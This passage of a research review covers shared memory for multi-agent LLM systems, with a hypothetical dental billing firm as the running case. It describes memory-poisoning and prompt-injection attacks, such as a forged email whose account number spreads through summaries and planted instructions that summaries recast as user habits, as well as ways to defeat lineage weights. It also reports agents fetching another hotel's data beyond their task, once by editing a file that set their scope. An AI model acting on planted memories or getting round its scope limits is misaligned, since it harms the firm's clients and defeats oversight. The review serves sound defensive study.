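|---|---|---|
| 1, which support-2 wrote | Support agents lose it; billing agents can still read it for users who may use support agents | Every agent loses it |
| 2, which support-2 had read | Support agents lose it; billing agents keep it | Every agent loses it |
| 3, the summary | Support agents lose it only if its R(m) includes the mailbox | Every agent loses it if it lists the mailbox as a source; otherwise it stays readable with low trust |

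The agent support-2 can no longer read its own note because the note repeats what was in the mailbox. If it could still read the note, an agent could get around any future withdrawal of access by copying everything in advance.

Entry 3 is the hard case. Rezazadeh and colleagues define R(m) as the resources accessed while an entry was being created, which one can read either way for a summary written from memory. The safe reading is that a summary inherits the resources of everything it drew on:

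R(m₃) = R(m₁) ∪ R(m₂) = {accounts mailbox}

Support agents then lose access to entry 3 along with the other two. As with MAP-Graph's intersection of scopes, an entry that requires access to more resources has fewer readers. This works only if the software records which entries went into the summary.

MAP-Graph's revocation withdraws a source from every agent. That suits a forged email but not this case, because billing agents still need the mailbox. Collaborative Memory's rule fits a change of duties better. If the administrator restores the permission on Friday, entries 1 and 2 become readable again without anybody copying them back. The support-2 instance needs its own identity for the administrator to withdraw access from it alone.

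A read rule cannot remove text already in an agent's context. If support-2 retrieved entry 2 at 13:59, it can still mention the dispute to a caller at 14:05 or save the fact in a new entry. MAP-Graph's gate reduces this problem for actions because it rechecks the supporting entries when the agent proposes one. To stop the agent from repeating what it has read, the firm would have to end the session at 14:00 and start another with a fresh context.

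### Approval before sharing

A read rule limits who sees an entry, but it would still let every billing agent read a forged account number that billing-3 took from the mailbox. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that access control does not settle which notes should become common knowledge, and they propose deciding that separately.

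Their design separates four kinds of memory: each agent's own notes, common knowledge, an archive of older material, and the working state of current projects. Only notes proposed as common knowledge need full approval. The dental firm would therefore not have to check most of its 240 notes a day, although someone would still have to choose which notes to propose.

The approver can be a person, a committee or some other process, as long as it is clear who has the authority. A proposed note needs evidence that others can inspect, and the reviewer has to check the note against how the system currently behaves, because a false note can sound plausible. The record keeps who drafted the note, the evidence, who approved it and which version it replaced, along with any disagreements and rejected versions. When a correction replaces an entry, the old entry stays in the record.

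For example, billing-3 might propose the note about sixty days and attach the clinic's email. The head of accounts might approve it, while a sales manager objects that the contract says thirty days and that a receptionist sent the email. If Harlow's owner later denied agreeing to sixty days, an investigator could see both the approval and the objection.

Cuadros and colleagues don't want people to approve everything. Human approvers are slow, can be biased, and may not understand the subject. Automated tests work well when success is measurable, such as whether a command builds a program. Human judgment is more useful for questions such as whether agents with different roles should all adopt one agent's lesson. Agents repeat each other's mistakes if they share too little, but may all start making the same ones if they share too much.

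The researchers call the architecture "a design hypothesis rather than a proof of optimality" and support it with traces from one running system. In April 2026 that system had 12 event records, 10 of them approved, and 8 general principles, all approved by its operator. Before the approval process existed, an automatic memory file had collected three false entries, but nobody counted the true ones, so the error rate is unknown. Later, a review rejected a defective version of the system's registry and passed a corrected one.

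Approval didn't stop agents from making things up. One agent invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read, and the operator then approved a principle that agents should abstain in such cases. The traces suggest that approval is more useful for recording and correcting errors than for preventing them. However, they come from a very small system, with fewer event records in total than the number of notes a single instance at the dental firm writes in a day. Cuadros and colleagues leave open what should happen when several approvers disagree, which a larger firm would soon have to decide.

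### Copilot's repository memory

GitHub, which hosts software projects, already runs a shared memory for its coding assistant, Copilot. Contributors to a project propose changes through pull requests, which others review before merging. In an example from GitHub (2026), an experienced developer's pull request updates the same version number in three files. Copilot's review agent notices the pattern and stores the fact that the version numbers in those files must match. When a less experienced developer later changes only one of the files, the agent has that fact in its prompt and points out the omission.

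According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot creates such facts only during work started by somebody with write access to the repository. Everyone with access to Copilot Memory in that repository can then benefit from them, and Copilot doesn't use them in any other repository. Personal preferences stay with the user. When Copilot asks permission to store something, it states whether it will be a shared fact or a personal preference. GitHub announced this change in *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Organisations have to turn the feature on, but individual subscribers have it by default.

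These rules are much coarser than Collaborative Memory's, but they are probably enough. People who can use a repository's facts can already read the code behind them, so they learn little new from a stored fact. The accounts mailbox is different because only some of the firm's agents may open it.

Copilot also checks facts before using them. Each fact cites specific lines of code, and the agent has instructions to open those lines and store a correction if they contradict the fact. Facts expire after 28 days without use. To test the checks, GitHub planted false facts that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents found the contradictions in every case, but doesn't say how many cases there were. These false facts were also easy to catch. A harder test would use bad advice that cites a real line of code merged by a malicious contributor.

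The dental firm could copy this check by adopting Collaborative Memory's rule, under which any agent that may read an entry may also open the resources used to create it. Before relying on the note, a billing agent could look up the email about sixty days.

In GitHub's trials with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the review agent's comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. Both differences were statistically significant. GitHub reported these figures itself, and its trials compared memory with no memory, so they didn't measure how much of the gain came from sharing facts between contributors.

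A repository's administrators can switch off Copilot's memory, which stops it from storing or reading facts but doesn't delete the old ones. Owners can review and delete facts. GitHub's published example record has fields for the subject, the fact, its citations and the reason for storing it, but none that identifies the contributor, the agent or any earlier fact that the new one relied on. An owner who found a malicious fact could delete it, but would need some other record to find the session that wrote it or the facts that agents had since derived from it.

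## The case for tracking what each memory was derived from

Even a store that records who wrote every entry may not show which later entries agents derived from a malicious one.

Suppose billing-3 opens the email with the forged bank details on Monday and saves a note: "Harlow Dental has changed banks. Refunds go to account 4471." On Wednesday, billing-1 retrieves that note together with a genuine one about payment terms, and writes a summary of the clinic's account that includes the new number. Billing-3's note and the summary both have the correct author recorded, and only agents with permission read them. An investigator who looks up the summary's author finds billing-1, which did nothing wrong and never saw the email. If the firm deletes the email and billing-3's note, agents that read the summary will still send refunds to the thief.

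Lineage is the chain of links from the summary to billing-3's note and from that note to the email. Software can use those links to treat the summary as no more reliable than the email, no matter who signed the summary.

### How summaries lose their origin

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an instruction's source can be lost when a model condenses what an agent has seen into memory. In the paper's example, a web page contains the text "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup", and the model stores the instruction as part of the user's workflow. The stored sentence doesn't sound malicious, so a filter is unlikely to catch it, but in a later session the agent will mistake a stranger's instruction for the user's habit.

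In one experiment, six small open models wrote memories under a prompt that asked for helpful notes but not for sources. One set of 96 malicious cases came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the data an agent works with. Depending on the model, 96% to 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The harmful action followed in only 5% to 49% of cases, so counting only harmful actions would have made most of these memories look safe.

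The record of where information came from can also be lost before an agent saves a memory, when the software summarises a long session to save context space. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested this step in nine coding agents. Five of them first join the conversation into plain text, with typed labels showing who spoke. In those five, the summary presented a fake approval that an attacker had planted in a file or web page as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of trials. The other four keep the speaker in a separate field, and the same attack never worked on them. The planted text sometimes still reached their summaries, but as something the agent had read in a document. The code around the model therefore caused the loss, and a better model would not have fixed it.

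Memory products differ in how much they record about where a fact came from. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that Mem0 loses a fact's origin when it updates the fact, Memobase deletes the source messages after processing them, and Mastra's tool leaves no trail after it rewrites its log. Supermemory and Zep keep links to their sources. Zhu and Wu built a competing product, so this is a competitor's assessment. Zep (2026) notes that a fact a model has derived matches no source word for word. Searching old emails for the sentence therefore won't find where it came from.

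*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes persistence, where an agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where the poison spreads in later sessions to new entries or previously harmless ones. After propagation, deleting the original entry is not enough to remove the poison.

### What MemLineage records

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a store that keeps these links and uses them to block dangerous actions. Each entry has the following fields. The right-hand column shows billing-3's note.

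| Field | What it holds | Billing-3's note |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ID | A unique identifier | A long random-looking number |
| Content | The text, which the software may encrypt | "Refunds go to account 4471" |
| Writer | A user, agent, tool or outside source | Agent billing-3 |
| Source hash | A fingerprint of the original data | Fingerprint of the email |
| Context hash | A fingerprint of the prompt at the time of writing | Fingerprint of billing-3's context |
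| Trust level | A number from 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Parents | IDs of the entries behind this one | The stored email |
| Weights | The estimated influence of each parent | 0.9 |
| Time and nonce | The time of writing and a random value | Monday, 10:42 |
| Signature | A code computed from all the other fields | Made with billing-3's key |

A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. Somebody who still has the email can confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the email from the hash. The trust level is 0 for trusted entries, 1 for entries derived from trusted ones, 2 for entries derived from untrusted ones and 3 for external entries, so a higher number means a less safe entry.

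Each writer has a private key for signing and a public key that the host computer keeps in a register. Before an entry reaches an agent, the software checks the signature against the registered key and drops the entry if the check fails. Because the signature covers the trust level, an intruder who changes that level from 3 to 0 in the database makes the entry unusable. The software encodes every entry in one fixed format, since otherwise two different sequences of bytes could represent the same entry. These measures don't protect against an intruder who steals a private key.

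The software also adds a hash of each entry's ID and signature to an append-only log. The log uses the same method browsers use to audit website certificates. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, represents the whole log. Changing an old entry changes the root. An outsider can use a short list of hashes to verify that an entry is in the log, without a copy of the rest. To delete an entry, the host adds a marker with the entry's ID and the reason, but the original hash stays, so nobody can remove an entry and claim that it never existed.

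*MutMem* (2026) notes that several other systems sign memories. Signatures and logs can't show that an entry was true when billing-3 wrote it, and they protect only one route into the model's context. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a system that rejects unsigned memories, but an attacker can avoid the check by delivering the same false content as tool output.

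### How distrust passes from parent to child

MemLineage treats the memories as a graph. A link runs from entry *p* to entry *c* if *p* was in the model's context when the agent wrote *c*. The link's weight, w(p, c), is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how much *p* influenced *c*.

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives every entry in the context a weight of 1. The second has another language model read the parent and the new entry and score the influence, which requires an extra model call for each write. The third adds up the model's attention to each parent during writing, but this requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't usually provide. They report results for the first two and leave the attention method for later work.

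A new entry's trust level follows from its parents:

trust(c) = max over parents p of [w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

The bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The entry therefore takes the worst trust level among the parents that strongly influenced it.

Billing-1's summary has two parents. One is a note on payment terms from the head of accounts, with trust level 0 and a weight of 0.8. The other is billing-3's note, with trust level 3 and a weight of 0.6. If τ is 0.30, both count, and the summary gets level 3. Ten more genuine parents wouldn't change that, because the formula takes the maximum rather than an average. But if the scoring model had given billing-3's note a weight of 0.2, the software would have ignored it and labelled the summary as trusted.

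If every link on a path is strong, meaning it exceeds the threshold, the last entry is as suspect as the first, however many agents rewrote the text in between. Ouyang and Hou prove this by induction, showing that the claim holds for the first entry and that each strong link extends it to the next. A single weak link can stop distrust from passing further along the path. The default is to trust an entry that has no strong parent.

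### A threshold that loses the chain

Ouyang and Hou work out what happens if the scoring model sees less influence at each step of a long chain. In their example, the weight of link *K* is

w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

Suppose the forged email starts a chain of five links, leading to billing-3's note, then billing-1's summary, a weekly digest, a monthly report and a customer profile.

| Link | Weight | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.10 |
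|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Distrust passes | Distrust passes | Distrust passes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Distrust passes | Distrust passes | Distrust passes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Lost | Distrust passes | Distrust passes |
| 4 | 0.309 | Already lost | Distrust passes | Distrust passes |
| 5 | 0.216 | Already lost | Lost | Distrust passes |

With a threshold of 0.30, the monthly report still has level 3, but the software marks the customer profile as trusted even though it contains the thief's account number. Raising the threshold weakens the protection because the software ignores more parents. A developer who tested only one rewrite would see thresholds of 0.30 and even 0.50 work, and might not discover the problem until the store had accumulated summaries of summaries.

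Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for chains of five links, but they tested no values between 0.10 and 0.30. The actual limit in their example is just under 0.216, so 0.20 would also work. A threshold of 0.10 is too high for some longer chains, since the eighth link would have a weight of about 0.07. These weights come from a formula in a script, and nobody knows yet how quickly a real scoring model's estimates would fall.

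Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids the problem, because distrust then passes at any threshold below 1. However, an entry then inherits distrust from everything in the context, including text that had no effect on it.

### The check before a sensitive action

When an agent retrieves a memory, MemLineage's software places the text between markers that show its trust level. The agent can read and use an untrusted memory, but a restriction applies when the model requests a sensitive action, such as a payment, an outgoing email or a file change. A gate outside the model then finds the retrieved memories mentioned in the request's parameters and checks their trust levels.

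A rule can also specify which kinds of source may supply each parameter. For example, it might require a refund's recipient to come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user. Suppose billing-1 asks to refund £200 to account 4471. The amount comes from the firm's invoice system, but the account number comes from a level 3 entry. Depending on the firm's settings, the gate can refuse, ask a person, or remove the suspect text from the prompt and let the model try again. It can also replace the account number with one from a trusted source, if there is one, and let the refund proceed.

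The cryptography adds little delay. On a single processor core, a write took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7, while a call to a large model takes hundreds of milliseconds. But producing a proof that an entry is in the log may become a problem as the log grows. It took 18 times as long with 256 entries as with 16, an increase roughly in proportion to the log's size. The dental firm, which writes 240 notes a day, would reach 256 entries on the second day. These times exclude the extra model call for scoring influence.

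### How MemLineage performed

Ouyang and Hou tested three setups (no defence, signatures with a log, and full lineage) against three families of attack. In the first, modelled on an attack called AgentPoison, a writer without a registered key plants a memory. In the second, modelled on MemoryGraft, the poison arrives by a route the agent treats as legitimate, so the entry has the agent's valid signature. In the third, which they call "sleeper-via-derivation", the agent reads hostile material, summarises it and saves the result under its own name, as in the case of billing-3.

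| Defence | AgentPoison style | MemoryGraft style | Sleeper via derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log | Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Full lineage | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack fails |

These results are good evidence that signatures alone miss the hard cases, though this is almost true by definition. In the main test, a script plays the attacker and the agent, with no live calls to a language model. Every link has a weight of 1, and each run gives the same result. The table therefore confirms that the code follows the rule, but it doesn't measure how often a real scoring model would miss a parent.

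The tests with live models were small. In one test, an agent summarised an outside document, then recalled only the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini took it in 2 of 10. Neither model took it in any trial with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, so MemLineage had nothing to block.

Ouyang and Hou also ran GPT-5.3-Codex on AgentDojo, using six pairs, each combining a user's banking task with an attacker's goal. In the default setting, the attacker succeeded in one of the six pairs without lineage and in none with it. They then deliberately made the agent vulnerable by having it treat workflow records in a tool's output as trusted instructions. With this change, the attacker succeeded in all six pairs both without a defence and with signatures alone, but in none with any version of MemLineage.

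The vulnerable setting helps isolate the gate's effect, since a cautious model would resist some attacks itself, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in practice. AgentDojo also has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these runs didn't test whether untrusted information stays marked as untrusted after repeated summarizing. The benchmark also supplied the correct bill details as trusted values for the gate. A company would need its own source for these, such as its invoice system.

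The user's task sometimes went unfinished even when the attack was blocked. In the vulnerable setting, refusing the payment left only two of the six tasks completed, the same number as with no defence. Removing the suspect text and retrying completed four, but the model kept repeating the bad request, and the gate had to block 31 calls. Replacing the bad values also completed four tasks, and the gate blocked four calls.

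### Trust labels that the model cannot edit

Xu and colleagues reach a similar goal without estimating influence. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) stores each memory as

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e)

Here *c* is the content, *s* the source, *τ* the trust level (MemLineage uses the same letter for its threshold), *h* the history of changes, *r* the risk labels and *e* a flag for outside material. The model writes only *c*. The platform fills in the rest from its own records of where the text arrived and what the user clicked. The phrase "confirmed by the user" in a forged email may end up in *c*, but it does not affect *τ*.

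The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A claim in a memory can have no more authority than its least trusted supporting source, so if a trusted tool reads an outsider's email, its output counts as external. Only an event that the platform records can raise the level, and the event must match the user, target, type of action and scope.

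When the model requests an action, PPMF first identifies the memories behind it. If the request cites memory IDs, PPMF uses those. Otherwise it looks for memories recorded with the same target, such as an account number, web address or file. If several match, it uses the least trusted one. If the match is unclear, it considers everything the agent retrieved. Reading requires only external trust, opening a saved workflow requires user history, and sending an email, paying money or changing a password requires a user's confirmation.

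For the refund to account 4471, the gate would find billing-1's summary and billing-3's note, both marked external, and block the payment until a person confirmed that account. A confirmed memory about Harlow's delivery address wouldn't unblock the payment, because it concerns a different target.

Xu and colleagues built one set of cases from records of AgentDojo runs. All 629 attacks in it succeeded without a defence, and about 52% succeeded against a filter that looked for risky text. None got past PPMF, which allowed all 97 legitimate actions. In a test with a working web server, where success meant an actual purchase, deletion or similar change, all 20 attacks succeeded without a defence. The text filter reduced this to 6 but also blocked all 5 legitimate actions. PPMF stopped every attack and allowed all 5 legitimate actions.

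The test cases made these perfect scores easy to achieve. Malicious actions relied on outside material without a confirmation, while legitimate ones had a confirmation on record, so a gate that checks exactly those labels will separate the two. Xu and colleagues say that zero successful attacks is not a claim of universal robustness.

Their comparison of partial versions is more informative. In the synthetic cases, searching an ordinary summary for signs of origin stopped none of the attacks, because summarising had already removed them. Asking the model to mention sources in the text, without a gate, let 97% to 100% of those attacks succeed. A gate without reliable labels stopped the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action in those cases. A firm therefore needs to record the origin before the model summarises anything and check it when the agent acts.

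| | MemLineage | PPMF |
|---|---|---|
| How a new entry gets its trust level | From parents whose estimated influence is above a threshold | From the platform's record of its sources |
| Protection of the label | The writer's signature and a log | Only the platform can write it |
| If the origin is missing | Trusted by default | Unknown, so high-risk actions need confirmation |
| What can release a blocked action | A value from a permitted source, or the user | A recorded confirmation for the same target |

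PPMF has the better default for refunds, since a missing record leads to a question instead of a payment. MemLineage keeps the ID of each parent, which makes it easier to trace a summary back to the email. PPMF's matching works best for claims that contain an identifier, such as an account number, and is harder to apply to claims like "Harlow is a reliable payer." Neither team tested a group of agents like the dental firm's twelve. Xu and colleagues say they did not fully cover shared memory or the transfer of authority between agents, and Ouyang and Hou assume that one computer keeps the log.

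### When the links are wrong

The most serious objection to lineage is that software can only estimate which memories influenced a new one. Ouyang and Hou demonstrate three ways to exploit this under MemLineage's default settings. In the first, the agent saves a summary without declaring its untrusted parent and without a retrieval beforehand, so the software finds no parent and marks the summary as trusted. In the second, the software finds the parent, but the attacker has lowered its weight to 0.20, so it is excluded by the threshold of 0.30. The third uses the long chain with falling weights.

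Their software may also miss parents when there is no attacker. It treats only the memories from the agent's latest search as candidate parents for the next write. If billing-1 searches for Harlow's bank details, then for its payment terms, and then writes a summary, only the payment terms are candidates. The bank details are still in the model's context, but the summary won't be linked to them unless the caller declares them. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) raises a related problem. Some frameworks insert memories into the prompt automatically, without a tool call that a monitor can log.

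The scoring model is another target because it has to read text that may come from the attacker. Ouyang and Hou quote this text, tell the model to treat it only as data, and limit its length. If the scoring service times out, the software assigns a low weight, which they describe as the safe outcome. But under their default rule, a parent with a weight below the threshold doesn't count.

Ouyang and Hou offer stricter settings in reply. A firm can block sensitive actions that rely on a memory with no known parents, and it can set the threshold to zero so that any positive influence counts. Together with a lower threshold for long chains, these settings stopped all three attacks in the scripted tests. They concede that no setting can recover a parent the software never observed.

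A firm could instead reconstruct the links between memories and their sources afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines records of an agent's run for similarities of meaning and signs of cause and effect. On 400 scenarios, it traced outside material to sensitive actions better than FIDES, an earlier system. Because NeuroTaint works offline, it can help explain a bad refund but can't prevent one. It also needs records of the run, so a firm that keeps only the finished memories can't use it.

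PPMF has less to estimate, but it depends on correct labels. About 9% of attacks succeeded when Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, and about 11% succeeded when they relabelled 10% of risky actions as harmless reading. PPMF is not meant to stop attacks in which a person really does confirm the thief's account number, perhaps after a convincing phone call.

### Useful work that cautious labels block

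Most of what the dental firm knows about its clinics comes from emails, and an email counts as external whether the clinic or a thief sent it. MemLineage would assign its lowest trust level to both the true note about sixty days and the false one about account 4471. If agents couldn't use external material, they would have very little information about the clinics.

Both designs restrict actions but not recall. A billing agent could still tell a caller that Harlow pays after sixty days, but it would need a better source to move money. Ouyang and Hou compared versions of the check on 13 legitimate actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted material. A gate that refused whenever anything untrusted was present allowed none of them. A gate that checked each parameter separately allowed 9, some with corrected values, and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

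PPMF blocks more legitimate actions when it has incomplete information. With 20% of its source labels missing, it let no attacks through, but the share of legitimate actions it allowed fell to 81%. With complete labels, it allowed only 79% when the search returned ten memories from a store with many distracting ones, because the memory that recorded the user's confirmation often wasn't among them. It allowed 99% when the search returned twenty. In a separate test, one confirmation was enough to release each blocked action, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure how quickly people tire of confirming. If the firm's staff see fifty such requests a day, they may start approving them unread.

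*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that lineage tracking is inadequate whether it trusts or distrusts memories of unclear origin by default. In its tests on three models, trusting them let 78% of attacks through when the agent had summarised the hostile text itself. Distrusting them stopped those attacks but blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. With either default, 74% of attacks succeeded when a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text. The paper promotes a rival design, which scored perfectly on the same tests, so the comparison needs independent replication. The attacks through trusted tools are a good reason to adopt PPMF's rule that a tool's output inherits the trust level of whatever the tool read.

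Restricting actions also does not prevent some harms. Suppose the forged email had instead said that Harlow now pays after ninety days. A billing agent that believed it would not send a reminder, and a gate that checks requested actions would miss this because the agent requested none. Similarly, support-2 could read the false account number to somebody on the phone without requesting an action for the gate to check.

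### Lineage does not stop a forbidden read

Suppose delivery-2 retrieves a note on Harlow's overdue debts. The head of accounts wrote it, the signature is valid and its trust level is 0. MemLineage would not flag the note, because its labels measure whether an entry is safe to act on, and this note is. Ouyang and Hou explicitly exclude the disclosure of private memories from their threat model.

The reply is that read rules can do this job, using a list of parents as the record of sources they need for summaries. MAP-Graph already uses one list for both purposes. But the two uses require treating weak links differently. A parent that contributed a single word may be too minor to make a summary dangerous, yet that word could be the name of a clinic in financial trouble. A firm that uses MemLineage's graph for read rules should therefore count every parent, whatever its weight.

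## Do read limits hold in running systems?

Advocates of separate stores doubt that a shared store checks permissions on every read, because a memory service offers many ways to reach an entry and a programmer may have forgotten the check in one of them. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy* that if *n* tools read from *m* tables, there are up to *n* × *m* places to leave out the check. Each omission exposes data without causing an error.

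Advocates of sharing reply that engineers can prevent such omissions and test for them. Baig and colleagues developed two ways to prevent them in a system that holds many hotels' data. One sends every query through a single module that adds the filter and rejects raw database queries, but code that bypasses the module can still read every hotel's data. The other makes the database do the filtering and gives the application no permission to read the underlying tables, so code that tries to bypass the filter gets an error.

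The team's live system used the module because changing the production database required approval. It passed 225 of the team's 228 automated checks. In the other three, the software rejected a bad input but reported the wrong reason.

### The condition a store has to meet

The most detailed test of a live memory service comes from Margalit and colleagues, who first define what a safe read is. Let *b* be the agent making a request, r(b) the set of entries the store returns to it, *s* the scope of an entry *m*, and *G* the firm's access policy. Then

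m ∈ r(b) ⟹ auth(b, s, G)

In words, the store may return an entry only if the policy entitles the requesting agent to it under the entry's full scope.

The word "full" matters because scopes are nested. In MemClaw, agents belong to groups called fleets, and fleets belong to a tenant. Suppose the dental firm is the tenant and each agent type is a fleet of four. If billing-3 saves a private note, all twelve instances pass a check on the tenant, four pass a check on the fleet, and only billing-3 passes a check on the agent. Software that stops after the tenant check would show the note to eleven instances that shouldn't see it.

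A store that never returned anything would also satisfy this condition, so a useful test has to count the permitted entries the store fails to return as well as the forbidden entries it returns.

### How MemClaw decides who may read

According to MemClaw's *Governed memory*, an entry can be private to its author, visible to the author's fleet, or visible across fleets to agents with permission. By default, the fleet can see it, so billing-3 shares a note with the other billing agents unless it chooses otherwise. The paper's architecture also has a "restricted" scope for entries under a special policy.

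Each agent has a trust level, which determines its rights. (MemLineage's trust levels are different, since they rate how safe an entry is to act on.) MemClaw's *Trust Levels* defines four:

| Level | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1, the default | Its own fleet | Its own fleet |
| 2 | Every fleet in the tenant | Its own fleet |
| 3 | Every fleet in the tenant | Every fleet, and it may delete entries |

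The paper describes level 0 as read-only, so a tester would have to find out which rule applies before counting a level 0 read as a leak. An administrator's key bypasses all the levels.

These rules depend on knowing which agent is asking. MemClaw's gateway can replace a claimed agent ID with an authenticated one only if the agent has its own key. By default, an agent that connects with a customer-wide key gets level 1 and effectively chooses its own home fleet, which is the fleet it names in its first write. MemClaw recommends creating a separate key for each agent in production.

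An experiment by Baig and colleagues shows why the model shouldn't control this choice. Their agents worked for a user who had rights to three hotels but was working on one. In one version, the tool had a field where the agent could specify the hotel. When the user gave an ordinary business reason for comparing hotels, agents requested data from another of the three hotels in 26 of 41 trials, though the task didn't call for it. The server supplied the data every time.

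The researchers then removed the field. In 56 trials, no agent obtained another hotel's data through the tool, but in 12 the agent got it by editing a file that set which hotel it could see. A platform therefore has to keep the agent's identity and scope where the agent can't edit them.

### 192 attempts to read eight secrets

Margalit and colleagues wrote a test program, ArgusFleet, that sends requests to the live MemClaw service. On 30 May 2026 they ran it on a new tenant with four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. Each secret contained a unique marker so the program could recognise it in a reply. The program then tried to obtain all eight secrets on behalf of each of the 24 agents, making 192 combinations.

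| | The author | Others in its fleet | Other fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fleet secrets | 4 allowed | 20 allowed | 72 forbidden |
| Four private secrets | 4 allowed | 20 forbidden | 72 forbidden |

It tried each combination by direct lookup, which requests an entry by its ID, and by search, with the secret's text as the query.

| Route | Forbidden entries returned | Permitted entries missing |
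|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 164 of 164 | 0 of 28 |
| Search | 72 of 164 | 4 of 28 |

The program made these requests with a customer-wide key, which is allowed to read everything the tenant owns, so the very poor lookup figure doesn't show a fault. The lookup code could not distinguish these requests from one caller with full rights asking for eight entries many times.

Margalit and colleagues found the real fault with a much smaller test. They created keys for two individual agents in the same fleet, one at level 1 and one at level 2, and confirmed that the gateway recognised both. The level 1 agent then looked up an entry from another fleet and received it, although its level allowed reads only within its own fleet. The lookup code checked only whether the entry's tenant matched the caller's, and never used the agent's identity.

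At the dental firm, this fault would have let delivery-2 read billing's notes on overdue debts if it had the notes' IDs. Long, random IDs are hard to guess, but agents can come across them. For example, if the store tracks lineage, a summary open to delivery agents could list the ID of a billing note they aren't allowed to read.

Knowing the ID of another agent's memory can also let a user change it. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, considers a user who tries to approve, delete or merge a memory this way. The project's review screen now checks the agent as well as the ID. It gives the same message for every refusal, so users can't tell which check failed. However, all its operators still share one key, so the screen can't give them different rights.

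MemClaw's operators fixed the lookup code the next day by adding the filter that the search code already had. The researchers then ran 96 more lookups with agents' own keys:

- None of the 36 forbidden lookups by level 1 agents succeeded.
- All 36 lookups in other fleets by level 2 agents succeeded, as their level allows.
- All 12 lookups within an agent's own fleet succeeded.

These add up to 84. The paper doesn't break down the other 12, but it reports no leaks in any of the 96. The service now responds to a forbidden lookup as if the entry didn't exist.

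With 36 forbidden attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 9.6%. That probably overstates the remaining risk on this route, because the code consistently either applies the rule to a given kind of request or doesn't. For the same reason, a thousand more lookups would not reveal a missing check in another function. MemClaw's claim that it checks trust levels on every call to the service was false for direct lookups on 30 May.

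### 72 leaks in one experiment and none in another

The search results are harder to interpret. In another ArgusFleet experiment on the same day, an agent wrote 40 facts for its fleet. Three other agents in the fleet searched for each fact and found it in 117 of 120 searches. Two agents from outside the fleet also searched for each fact and found none in 80 searches.

Search returned forbidden entries in 72 of 164 attempts in one experiment and in 0 of 80 in the other. The 95% confidence intervals for the leak rate are 36.5% to 51.6% and 0% to 4.6%, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

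Margalit and colleagues report both figures but don't explain the difference. They say that search applied the fleet filter only partially and combined it with ranking by similarity. Ranking can push a permitted entry out of the results, since a search returns at most 20 entries and others may rank higher, but it can't bring back a forbidden entry that the filter has excluded. Ranking doesn't explain the zero either, because agents inside the fleet found nearly all the facts, and an unfiltered search should have found them for outsiders too.

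The first experiment's totals, 72 leaks and 4 missing entries, are exactly what would result if search returned the fleet secrets to all 24 agents and never returned a private secret, even to its author. That would mean that the fleet filter had no effect and that the service hid private entries from a key with no agent attached. The match could be a coincidence, and somebody could check it against the researchers' published logs. But this pattern wouldn't explain why outsiders found none of the 40 facts in the other experiment, which were also fleet entries. Perhaps the search requests in the two experiments were worded differently.

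The 72 leaks also came from searches with the customer-wide key, which was allowed to read those entries. They are evidence that a filter failed to restrict results as requested, but they don't prove that an agent could read entries it had no right to read. Testing that would require searching with agents' own keys, and the researchers report no such test before or after the fix.

The company's account for a wider audience, MemClaw's *AI memory is a distributed-systems problem* (2026), reports the zero but omits the 72, and claims that search "enforced the full predicate". The paper contradicts that claim, so a firm choosing a memory service should rely on the paper.

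### Four-step chains and contradictory notes

ArgusFleet also tested whether MemClaw preserves an entry's history. It wrote 50 chains of four linked entries, and each chain described an invented incident from observation to hypothesis, mitigation and verification. It then followed the links back from the last entry in each chain. It recovered all 50 chains, with the right writer at every step, and a typical step took 0.29 seconds.

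This shows only that MemClaw can keep and return the parent IDs it is given, since ArgusFleet put the parent's ID into each new entry. The experiment didn't test whether a system can identify the sources of an entry, such as when billing-1 writes a summary from billing-3's note. MemClaw also accepts only ten writes a second from each tenant. Earlier runs that exceeded this limit lost parts of some chains, while the successful run kept to eight writes a second.

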